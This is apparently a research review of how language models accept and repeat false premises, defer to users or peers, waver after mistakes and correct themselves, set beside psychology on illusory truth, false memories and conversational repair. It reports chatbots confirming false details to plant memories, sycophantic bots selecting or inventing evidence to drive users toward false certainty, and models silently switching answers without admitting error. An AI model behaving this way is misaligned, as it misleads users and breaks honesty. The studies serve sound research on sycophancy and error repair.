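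In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß asked models about the positions German parties took on 38 issues before the 2024 European elections. They asked about each position directly ("Is it true that...?") and also with loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the truth. One loaded question asked whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not support permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD does support them. Llama-3-8B replied that many voters were angry.

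| Model | Accepted the false premise | Unclear answer | Rejected it or admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Ignorance explains only part of this. Lachenmaier and colleagues put six direct questions to each model about each fact and asked every loaded question three times. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it still rejected the false premise all three times for only 53% of the loaded questions. The researchers suggest that models imitate the way people avoid contradicting each other, citing as support that GPT-4o got 89.5% of the direct questions right when the correct answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no.

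Reasoning helps models answer questions that take a false claim for granted, but it does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question presupposed a claim, on a scale from 0 to 4. From the lowest level to the highest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on false claims fell from 73.2% to 46.5% without reasoning, and from 78.9% to 52.9% with it. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy with a medium amount of reasoning fell from 78.8% to 29.6%.

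These are good reasons to take the pessimistic prediction seriously, but the studies only test how models respond to a user's false premise, without the model having stated the same falsehood first. Having stated it first might make a model even less likely to object. It might also make no difference, in which case the assistant's mistake matters only because it gave the user the false premise.

### Building on a false premise over several turns

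*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the user builds on the premise. Models answered six questions about a photograph. The third question presupposed something the picture did not show, such as that an animal was running. The fourth referred back to it with a word like "it", the fifth asked for a conclusion based on it, and the sixth told the model to look closely at the picture again. The falsehood began with the user, as in the political study.

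The table shows accuracy for four of the 11 models, on 2,000 of these conversations.

| Model | Question with the false premise | Refers back to it | Asks for a conclusion | Look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Seed-1.6 | 69% | 64% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57% | 27% | 9% | 69% |

Gemini and Qwen often objected when the premise first appeared but rarely did two questions later. GPT-5 and Seed-1.6 objected about as often at both points, so the decline isn't inevitable.

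Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing text of the conversation, which they think crowds out the picture. Their design can't establish this, because each turn used a different kind of question and there were no matching conversations without the false premise. Accuracy had already fallen sharply at the second question, from 68% to 39% for GPT-5, before the user said anything false.

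*FPCO-Dialog* (2026), another test with pictures, also gives reason for doubt. One model corrected about 63% of false premises at the sixth turn and 65% at the tenth. The subject of the premise mattered far more than the turn. At the sixth turn, the model corrected 90% of false premises about identity and 22% of those about location.

The most encouraging result in MM-Snowball came from the sixth question, where the user told the models to look at the picture again. All 11 did better than they had on the fifth question. This suggests that models often go along with a false premise while they are doing something else, but can still reject it when someone directs them to the evidence. The museum assistant has no picture to return to, so its nearest equivalent would be to look up the date.

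### Agreement among several speakers

Several participants might also repeat a model's mistake back to it, as in a group chat or a team of AI agents. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their mistakes when all six gave the right one.

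The main finding, that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, comes from comparing these figures with a condition in which the peers were divided. In that condition, models lost 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their mistakes. Unanimously wrong peers raised the share of right answers lost by 47 percentage points, while unanimously right peers raised the share of mistakes corrected by 19 points.

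However, that baseline favored the right answer, which three of the divided peers gave while the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models would therefore have abandoned fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones in the baseline, which makes the gap look larger. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen2.5-7B moved to the peers' answer more than 95% of the time, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

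In this study the falsehood came from the peers, and in the cases that produced the main result the model had begun with the right answer. Sometimes the peers' wrong answer must have matched the model's own mistake, which would have been the closest thing to an echo, but Qu and colleagues did not report those cases separately. Like Tran's, the study shows that a stated answer can pull a model away from what it would otherwise say, even without an argument. An echo also states an answer, so it might pull a model back to 1665 just when it was about to recall 1666.

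### Wavering after a wrong answer

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, found that conversations that begin with a model's mistake, as the museum conversation does, are less stable than others. If an echo or other encouragement fixed a mistake firmly in place, these conversations should settle down instead. After a model answered a question, the researchers continued the conversation to 20 turns with stock prompts, which ranged from "Great! Continue." to requests for reflection and criticism.

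A probe scored each reply for how likely it was to be false. The size of a spike across three replies in a row, with scores S₁, S₂ and S₃, is |S₃ − 2S₂ + S₁|. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.1, while a steady climb of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0. On average, a conversation's largest spike was more than twice as big if the conversation began with a false answer. When one conversation of each kind was compared, the one that began with a false answer had the larger spike about 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the model.

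Some of the wavering is visible in the text of the printed examples, although a spike is not itself a correction. One question asked for a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. The model answered *The Book of Mormon* and kept that answer after the user said, "Great! Continue." When the user asked it to reflect on its answer, it gave the right title, *A Very Merry Unauthorized Children's Scientology Pageant*. The user replied, "Good. What's the next step?" and the model went back to *The Book of Mormon*.

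All six printed examples contain a correction, and each correction followed a request to reflect or analyse, never encouragement alone. In five examples the model then returned to its mistake, usually after a prompt that opened with praise. So wavering is common in conversations that include encouragement, but the examples give no reason to think that encouragement leads to correction. They also don't show that praise locks in whatever came before it, because in those five cases the model abandoned a right answer the user had just praised. Deng and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate instability, and all the conversations mixed several kinds of prompt, so the effect of any one kind remains unknown.

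The instability persisted when the researchers instructed models never to contradict the user or point out a mistake. The spikes still distinguished false starts from true ones about as well as before. In the conversations the researchers read, models often stopped following the instruction after four or five turns and began revising what they had said.

### What follows for the echo itself

Only two of these studies compare agreement with a neutral reply after a model's own mistake.

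| Study | Who introduced the falsehood | Does it isolate the effect of agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Tran | The model | Yes, but models corrected very few mistakes in either condition |
| Kumaran and colleagues | The model | Yes, with agreement from a second model, but no answers changed in either condition |
| Lachenmaier and colleagues | The user | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | The user | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Simulated peers | No |
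| Deng and colleagues | The model | No |

The fourth premise is therefore unproven for an echo that only restates the claim. In small models, an echo like "Right, 1665" appears to make little difference to a mistake the model would have kept anyway. It might still make a mistake harder to undo if the model would otherwise have corrected it. One reason to suspect this is that right answers were more stable when a user had repeated them.

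The case is stronger for an echo that builds on the claim, though it rests on inference. Models often accept a false premise when a question takes it for granted, even when they could correct it, and they would probably do the same with a premise they had supplied themselves. But this would also happen if the user had not first acknowledged the answer and had just asked, "What else from 1665 could I show next to the fire?" The harm would come from the form of the question, and an earlier "Right, 1665" might add nothing to it.

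The two opposed predictions may both be correct, for different requests. In the experiment where repeating a false step in a user's message helped, the researchers had asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the studies where models deferred to the user, the request included the falsehood but was about something else. If this explanation is right, an echo would make the assistant more likely to find the mistake when the user asks it to check the date, and less likely to mention it when the user asks for a panel title. Users who have accepted a date have little reason to ask for a check, so the second kind of request is probably much more common.

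## What accepting and repeating a claim does to the user

The museum user could still catch the mistake by opening a reference book. The fifth premise of the lock-in argument is that a user who has written "Right, 1665" becomes less likely to object. They might believe the date more firmly, or just stop thinking of it as something to check. Testing the premise requires comparing people who restate a claim with people who only read it, but most of the relevant experiments compare something else.

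### Repetition and perceived truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, showed people a set of statements, then had them rate the truth of repeated and new ones immediately or after a day, a week or a month. Among the 567 people they analysed, the average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones, and the effect appeared at all four intervals.

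Repeating a claim reliably makes it seem truer, but the effect is small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 results from 182 studies and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for inflated results from small studies. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia up to 27 times, and perceived truth kept rising with repetition, although the second exposure added the most.

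The effect depends a good deal on what people do when they first see or hear a statement. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, it was 0.47 when people just read or heard the statements at first, and 0.10 when they judged their truth straight away. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, so a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably does little to reduce the effect. Signals that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

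Whether a user repeats a claim as a question or a statement may also affect how much they believe it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found that processing unfamiliar claims as questions reduced the truth effect but did not eliminate it. A user who types "1665?" may therefore be slightly less convinced than one who types "Right, 1665".

These experiments mostly use statements that people have no particular reason to believe. The museum user already had a reason to believe the date, because the assistant had given it in answer to their question, so repetition may add little. A user who wrote only "Thanks" would also see 1665 again in the assistant's next draft. The illusory truth effect helps explain why a wrong date comes to feel familiar, but the effect doesn't depend on the user being the one who repeats it.

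### Saying it to someone else

Research on the "saying is believing" effect does compare people who produced a message with people who didn't. In a study by Higgins and Rholes (1978), people read an essay about a man whose behaviour could seem either adventurous or reckless. They expected to describe him to someone who they had heard either liked or disliked him. Those who wrote a description slanted it to suit that person's opinion, and their own memory of the essay later leaned the same way, even if they first tried to recall it two weeks afterwards. People who expected to write a description but never did so didn't show this effect.

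Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested whether producing the message is enough. They had 65 students in Cologne describe a man, Michael, to a listener, Armin, who supposedly had to identify Michael from the description. Ten minutes later, the students heard that Armin had succeeded or failed. They then wrote down what they remembered of the original text about Michael, and two raters scored how favourable each account was, from −5 to +5.

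| What the students heard | Armin liked Michael | Armin disliked Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Armin identified him | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| Armin failed to identify him | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Speakers' memory shifted only when the listener seemed to have understood. In a second experiment, it shifted only when the listener belonged to their own group, and their trust in the listener's judgement accounted for the difference between groups. Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that people come to believe what they say when they feel they share a view of the world with the listener.

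If this extends to chatbots, the assistant's reply after the user repeats the claim may matter more than the repetition itself. By suggesting the title "Two Disasters, One Year", the assistant signals that the user's message succeeded. Questioning the date instead might have prevented the effect. It is an open question whether users feel that they share a view of the world with a chatbot, and the answer probably varies with how much they trust it.

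The subject matter also differs, since a date leaves no room for the slanted description that an ambiguous character allows. "Right, 1665" just copies the assistant's words. The remark about the plague is closer to the experiments, because the user interprets the date in their own words. An echo that adds the user's own reasoning is therefore more likely to change what they believe than one that only repeats a figure.

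### Corrections that leave something behind

A user who learns the right date may still think partly in terms of the old one. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and the standard demonstration comes from Johnson and Seifert (1994). People read 10 to 15 short reports about a warehouse fire. One report implies that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids there, and a later one retracts this. The readers then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

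*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that readers who see the correction usually rely on the claim about flammable liquids less than readers who don't see it, but often more than readers who never heard the claim. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* adds that this happens even when people remember the correction, and even when researchers warn them in advance that misinformation tends to persist.

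The readers in these experiments never restated the false report, so an assistant's original mistake can have this effect whether or not anyone repeats it. The effect may be weaker for a date than for a cause. Retracting the claim about the liquids leaves the fire unexplained, while correcting 1665 to 1666 supplies a replacement. Conclusions the user drew from 1665 are more likely to persist, since correcting the date may not bring them to mind.

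People can still change their minds about a chatbot's claim after stating how much they believe it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot that asserted a common misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. They rated their belief in the claim on a seven-point scale, chatted some more, and then received a correction. Belief fell by 2.79 points when the correction came from the same bot, 3.00 when it came from an "expert" bot, and 2.61 when it came from a webpage, with no reliable difference between the three.

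Rating a claim is a weaker commitment than building on it, and the bot's correction was thorough, asking for the user's reasoning and then challenging it with evidence. The study also had no uncorrected group, so it can't show how much of the fall the corrections caused. It does suggest that people don't cling to a chatbot's claim once they see good evidence against it.

People also rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the webpage (4.76) corrected it. Sen and Lee say that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but nobody in the study talked to a Drew that made no mistakes, so self-correction may have done some damage, though less than the alternatives.

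### Chatbots and false memories

Two experiments tested chatbots designed to mislead people about something they had just seen or read. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a crime. Three groups then answered questions about it, five of them misleading, through a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot run by a language model. A control group got no misleading questions. If someone confirmed a false detail, the language model chatbot told them they were right and elaborated on the detail.

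People who talked to the language model formed over three times as many immediate false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. The survey used the same kind of misleading questions, so something about the conversation must have caused the extra false memories. The bot's confirmations are a plausible cause. The assistant in the museum conversation also endorsed a falsehood after the user had gone along with it.

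In the second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article instead of watching a video. They then read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The summary and the chatbot each had an honest version and a misleading one. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately, and that participants had only one source and no personal stake in the material.

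In *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who worked on this research, told The Atlantic that one of the most powerful ways to alter a memory is to slip a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question. Such a question presupposes the falsehood.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the user's own agreement. Both also concern memories of an event, which a person can try to recall independently. The museum user has no memory of 1666, so they resist a false date even less, but the false date also doesn't replace anything they remember.

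### A perfect reasoner misled by agreement

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user who makes no errors of inference can still become certain of something false. News reports of people who developed outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots prompted the work.

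The user wants to know whether a claim H is true, for example that vaccines are safe. It is true (H = 1), but she starts at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that H is false, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
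3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π, it gives whichever report most strengthens her belief in the opinion she has just stated, inventing the evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and is always honest.

A report supporting the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if H is false as if H is true (3/5 ÷ 2/5), so each one multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. Each opposing report divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she passes 99% certainty once she has heard 12 more reports for the falsehood than against it, which puts her odds at about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²).

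Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. With an impartial bot (π = 0), this almost never happened. The rate rose with π to one half at π = 1. At that value, the bot's reports carry no information about the world, and the outcome depends on which opinion the user happened to state first.

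They then tried two remedies, separately and together. In the first, they let the bot select facts but not invent them. In the second, they told the user that the bot might be sycophantic, so she estimated π as she went along and discounted the bot's reports accordingly.

| Can the bot invent evidence? | Does the user know about sycophancy? | How often the user became certain of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
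| Yes | No | Rises with π to 50% |
| No | No | Lower, but still rises with π |
| Yes | Yes | Much lower; above the impartial bot's rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines |
| No | Yes | Low, but rises with π and is above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.2 |

A bot restricted to facts can mislead because it can usually choose which facts to report. When the user states the falsehood, a sycophantic bot can support it truthfully in 64% of rounds, because at least one of the two pieces of evidence favours it that often (1 − (3/5)²). An impartial bot would support it in 40%. Every report is accurate, but the user mistakes the selected reports for a random sample.

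Knowing that a bot may be sycophantic helps a user most when the sycophancy is blatant. If the bot nearly always agrees with her, she soon notices and stops treating its answers as evidence. If it flatters her only some of the time, its answers still seem informative, so she keeps adjusting her beliefs to fit them. She also has a harder time detecting that a bot is selecting facts to please her than that it is making things up. For informed users, the bot restricted to facts was more dangerous than the one that could invent claims.

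### What the result depends on

The first user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the bot's reports don't depend on what she has said. This is a version of counting one source twice. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well real people could resist the bot's influence. That seems fair for the informed user, but a real person who partly ignores a chatbot would do better than the naive first user.

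The result also requires the bot to be the user's only source. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, explored this with a related model in which the user's belief H, now measured as log-odds, changes continuously. In the simplest case, where the user has no prior leaning either way, its equation is:

- dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here a is the strength of the feedback, which combines how much the bot echoes the user with how much the user enjoys being echoed, and r is the user's tendency to drift back towards doubt. If a is below 2r, a slight leaning fades. Above that threshold, it grows until the belief settles at one extreme or the other, though strong enough outside evidence can still tip it back. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the equation to data from real users, so it illustrates how lock-in could work but is not evidence that it happens.

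The model of Chandra and colleagues differs most from the Great Fire case in where the falsehood begins. Its sycophantic bot has no view of its own and amplifies whatever the user says, whereas the museum user had no opinion about the date until the assistant supplied one. The closest match in the simulations, a bot that makes things up at random without regard to the user, also led some users to false certainty. For the naive user, it did so less often than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero. The match is imperfect because a random bot contradicts itself, while an assistant with 1665 in its transcript tends to repeat it.

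Those two bots differ only in whether the user's words affect the bot's next report. In the model, the user's statement therefore does harm only if the bot adapts to it. Tran's small models barely adapted to simple agreement, so that kind of agreement would add little harm in this way.

The finding about selected facts still applies here, since it doesn't matter who first stated the falsehood. The plague did peak in 1665, and an assistant could fill a panel with accurate details about that year, each making the date of the fire seem better supported. The simulated rates don't apply, because they depend on a hundred rounds of argument about one question, while the museum user may mention the date three or four times.

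### How often users question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users respond to an assistant's checkable claims or recommendations in two large collections of real chats. A language model sorted 368,644 replies into three groups: checking the answer ("What is your source?"), challenging it, or carrying on, which the researchers labelled accepting. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the replies.

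Users are therefore far from passive, but the figure doesn't show how often they catch mistakes, because the researchers did not assess whether the answers were right. A user who carried on may also have checked the answer elsewhere. Users who want to check an answer often have few sources to follow. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address, although some links may be missing from the published logs.

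The order of the replies offers an indirect test of the fifth premise. If accepting an answer made users less critical, they should challenge answers less often after accepting one. Users were indeed 24.6 percentage points less likely to challenge an answer if they had accepted the previous one than if they had challenged it. But some conversations contain far more challenges than others, which would produce a gap whatever the order of the turns. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the turns within each conversation, a gap of 18.3 points remained. Only about 6 points depend on the order, and some of that may reflect a run of bad answers rather than an effect of accepting one.

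In these data, accepting one answer seems to do little to stop users from challenging the next. The data don't cover the premise's narrower question of whether users will go back and challenge the claim they accepted.

Trust in the assistant may matter more than anything the user has typed. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, though trust helped when it was right.

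None of these studies compared people who restated a chatbot's false claim with people who only read it, to see how many in each group objected when they met contrary evidence. The fifth premise is plausible for a user who has explained the date in their own words and had the assistant approve, because that is the situation in which saying something changed what people remembered. There is a simpler reason to expect a user who only replies "Right, 1665" not to object. They had to ask for the date, so they don't know enough to dispute it, and the same would be true if they had replied "Thanks".

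## What a complete repair requires, and how models respond to one

The museum user is unlikely to dispute the date, so a correction will probably have to begin with the assistant, or with somebody else who raises a doubt. Sociologists have worked out from recordings how people correct themselves and each other. Their findings mostly concern misunderstandings, but they help to specify what an assistant should do once the date is in doubt.

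### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) sets out the basic account of repair in conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. It uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because speakers often repair words that contain no mistake, as when one speaker changed "the bell" to "the doorbell". Speakers also sometimes leave mistakes unrepaired. When a cosmetics seller said "which is the newest fragrances", neither she nor her customer fixed the grammar.

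Every repair is about some earlier words, called the trouble source. Someone initiates the repair by signalling a problem, and someone completes it, unless the attempt fails. These examples from the recordings show that the person who initiates a repair need not be the one who completes it.

| | The speaker completes the repair | The other person completes it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker initiates it | A woman says "this year I mean this quarter" | A man can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and his listener supplies "Dan" |
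| The other person initiates it | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks, "He is?" and Dan answers, "Well he was" | One person says "playing around", and the other offers "fooling around" |

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a "preference," meaning a pattern in how conversation works rather than anyone's wishes. The speaker gets the first chance, during the turn or just after it. The listener usually waits for the turn to end, and sometimes leaves a short silence in which the speaker can still fix the problem. A listener who steps in usually points out the problem without correcting it. When Ken says he likes a waiter, Al evidently knows the right word but only asks, "Wait-er?" and Ken corrects himself, "Waitress, sorry."

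A museum user who types "1665?" is in a weaker position than Al, because they may suspect the date without knowing the right one.

Schegloff and colleagues also explain why people who could correct a remark often don't. Anyone who understands a remark well enough to correct it can also reply to it, and most people just reply. When they do correct someone, they often hedge the correction or present it as a joke. The main exception seems to be talk with children and other learners. If the same habits hold in writing, the text that models learn from contains many replies to false remarks and few corrections.

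### The last regular chance

Sometimes a speaker discovers a problem only from the reply. In an example from *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992), Annie asks a colleague at a civil defence headquarters which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing them out, and she tells him that she means the roads, not the shelters. Her question is in first position, his reply in second, and her repair in third. According to *Third Turn Repair*, third-position repair is the most common kind that begins after the listener's next turn.

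Third position repairs draw on four components, nearly always in the same order:

1. A signal that a repair is coming, usually "no".
2. An acceptance of what the other person has just said, mainly when they have apologised or made an excuse.
3. A rejection of the misunderstanding, such as "I don't mean the shelters".
4. The repair itself, which often begins with "I mean".

Few repairs contain all four. Their main purpose is to give the other person another chance to respond, and Annie's colleague uses that chance to tell her about the roads.

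The listener may be the one who realises what went wrong, in fourth position. For example, a civil defence director phones a truck manager called Phil, but the manager's son, also called Phil, answers. The director greets him by name and asks whether he has had any requests for trucks, and the son replies, "Oh you want my daddy."

After that, Schegloff argues, conversation has no regular means of catching a misunderstanding. He adds that people may treat an interpretation that has gone unrepaired this long as effectively ratified. Ekberg, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, examines a rare exception, in which a speaker dealt with the trouble by giving an explanation after the exchange was over. Unlike a fourth position repair, the explanation did not lead to a new answer.

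The number of turns between the trouble source and these positions can vary. A caller to a radio show said that suburban teenagers don't usually rob for what they take. More than a page of transcript later, the host mentioned "the kid who robs a store", and the caller explained that he had meant school vandalism, not major crimes. The host's remark showed how he had understood the caller's earlier words, which gave the caller another chance to repair them. Likewise, people could have another chance to repair a mistake about the date of the Great Fire each time someone uses that date.

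### How far this extends to false facts

Third position repair depends on a difference between what one person meant and what the other understood. When the user writes "Right, 1665", they have understood what the assistant meant, so an assistant that checked the reply for misunderstanding would correctly find none.

Jefferson's *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* describes the closest human parallel. Listeners who could see that a statement was wrong let it pass, for example with an acknowledgement. When the speaker then corrected the statement, the listeners gave the corrected version the same response. So even an acknowledgement from someone who knows better is poor evidence that a claim is true.

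The research on repair therefore offers little help with noticing a factual mistake, but is more useful once someone has noticed it. Pointing out a problem and solving it are separate jobs that different parties can do. A repair should also make clear which earlier words it concerns and let the other person respond again.

Schegloff found very few fourth position repairs, which only partly supports the sixth premise of the lock-in argument, that late repairs are harder and less complete. He attributes their rarity to how well the earlier opportunities work, so late repairs could be rare without being difficult. Walker gave a better reason to expect difficulty, that a late objection has more claims to undo. By the time the user sends the panel to the printer, there are four claims to undo and an order that may cost money to cancel.

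### Correcting openly or in passing

People can pause a conversation to correct a mistake, or correct it while the conversation carries on. Conversation analysts call the first exposed correction and the second embedded correction, following Jefferson's *On exposed and embedded correction in conversation* (1987).

Schegloff gives an example that resembles embedded correction. Betty asks Ann if her husband, Bud, ended up not going golfing. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she can't go boating for a long time. Betty says "Awww", then asks, "Bud wasn't playing golf?" as though for the first time. Neither woman mentions the misunderstanding, and Betty gets her answer.

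An assistant does much the same if it writes "the fire of 1666" in its next draft without comment. That would be fine for a spelling mistake, or for a date that nobody had used. Here, a user who noticed the change would have two dates from the same source and no indication of which to trust.

*Over-Exposed Self-Correction* describes how speakers sometimes correct an error and then comment on it, repeat it, apologise for it or reject it. This can help them avoid looking incompetent or inconsiderate. An apology from an assistant may be polite, but it doesn't identify which parts of the panel the user needs to change.

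### Five parts of a factual repair

A complete repair of a false claim has five parts:

1. **Name the trouble source**: identify the earlier claim that was wrong.
2. **Withdraw it**: state that the claim no longer stands.
3. **Replace it**: give the right answer, or say that it is unknown.
4. **Revise the dependent claims**: find the later statements and decisions that relied on the mistake, and change those that no longer hold.
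5. **Check uptake**: find out whether the user has noticed the change and is now working from it.

The first three parts correspond roughly to the rejection and the repair itself in third-position repair, and the fifth to the new response that the repair allows. The fourth has no clear counterpart in third-position repair, because people catch the misunderstanding within a few turns, before many further claims are based on it.

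Suppose the assistant discovers the right date after the user has sent the panel to the printer. A full repair could read: "I gave you the wrong date for the Great Fire. It was in 1666, not 1665. That means the 350th anniversary was in 2016, and the fire came the year after the height of the plague, so the title 'Two Disasters, One Year' is wrong too. The plague date is still right. Can you stop the print run?"

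| Part | Silent switch to 1666 | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| Name the trouble source | Missing | "The wrong date for the Great Fire" |
| Withdraw it | Only implied, since the old date is still in the chat | "Not 1665" |
| Replace it | Done | "It was in 1666" |
| Revise dependent claims | Missing, so 2015 and the title remain | New anniversary, corrected plague link, title withdrawn |
| Check uptake | Missing | The question about the print run |

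The full version takes only five sentences, and a smaller mistake would need less. If nobody had used the date, "Sorry, 1666, not 1665" would cover everything except the check, and the user's next message might provide that.

The question at the end of the correction encourages the user to reply with more than "OK". A user who replies that they have stopped the printer has clearly understood what the correction affects, while one who replies "Thanks" may have read only the first sentence. The assistant can't reach a user who has already closed the chat, which is a reason to correct the date as early as possible.

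An assistant can also complete one part of a repair and fail at another. It might withdraw the date but leave the title, or correct the date in a new draft without saying that the old one was wrong. Even a thorough admission may not complete the repair, since self-criticism only partly reversed an earlier shift in the experiments on models' internal states. Studies of how models respond to correction have mostly tested the parts of a repair one at a time.

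### Withdrawing wrong answers and keeping right ones

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether models withdraw and replace wrong answers when a user questions them. They gave five models 5,111 arithmetic word problems, of which 2,511 had an answer and 2,600 did not. In one of the unanswerable problems, a girl sets out rows with −6 crayons in each.

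After each answer, the user replied in one of three ways:

- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The number 36 was always wrong for the answerable problems. The researchers call these replies third position repair. But the trouble source is the assistant's answer, so in Schegloff's terms the user initiates repair in the next turn, as Al did with the waitress.

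The table shows what happened on the answerable problems. The ranges cover the three replies.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral-7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, including most of their mistakes. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also gave up many right answers. Because it was right 95% of the time to begin with, this made it less accurate overall. By these rates, it corrected roughly 80 wrong answers and gave up between 700 and 1,050 right ones.

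The size of that loss is uncertain. Lachenmaier and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 37% for the DeepSeek model after the user's reply, but the rates in the table imply about 62%. Their scoring also required the right number in a set format, so they may have marked a reply of just "Yes, I'm sure" as wrong. The rates for corrected mistakes are less reliable for the stronger models, which made few mistakes. Claude got only about 50 of the answerable problems wrong, so its 12–24% is 6 to 12 corrections.

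Claude hardly ever abandoned a right answer on answerable problems. The paper's title calls it the "second-guesser" because of its behavior on unanswerable ones, where a model scored as correct if it declined to give a number. When Claude had wrongly given a number, it withdrew it 34–46% of the time after the two neutral questions. When the user suggested 36, Claude withdrew its number only 13% of the time and often gave another wrong answer instead. Across all the unanswerable problems, it answered 36 in 1,127 cases. GPT-4o did not show this tendency. An assistant that has no replacement for a false claim should say so, but several of the models were most likely to adopt the user's suggestion in this situation.

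When models gave a number for an unanswerable question, the share of answers that also pointed out something wrong with the question ranged from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude. These figures come from a simple classifier that was right only 75% of the time, but they still suggest that a model can name the trouble source and then carry on without acting on it.

The wording of the user's question mattered most for Mistral. It kept 92% of its right answers when the question repeated them, compared with 64% after a bare "Are you sure?" It also corrected the most wrong answers, 62%, when the question repeated them. The wording made little difference to how often GPT-4o, Phi-4 and the DeepSeek model corrected wrong answers. If Mistral's pattern held more widely, a user who asked specifically about the date would get a better check than one who expressed a general doubt.

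The third reply was a hard test because a suggested answer is usually worth considering in ordinary conversation. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 19 Dutch pairs who had to identify odd shapes together. When listeners initiated a repair, they proposed an interpretation 252 times, asked about a particular part 31 times, and made an open request such as "What?" 10 times. For the answerable problems, Lachenmaier and colleagues suggested only wrong answers, so a model could do well by ignoring every suggestion. In Tran's experiments, by contrast, supplying the right answer was by far the most effective way to correct a model.

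These models are also no longer current. The DeepSeek result still shows that training a model to reason does not guarantee good judgement about which answers to withdraw. None of the three replies contained evidence, so the right response was to rework the problem and change the answer only if the result differed.

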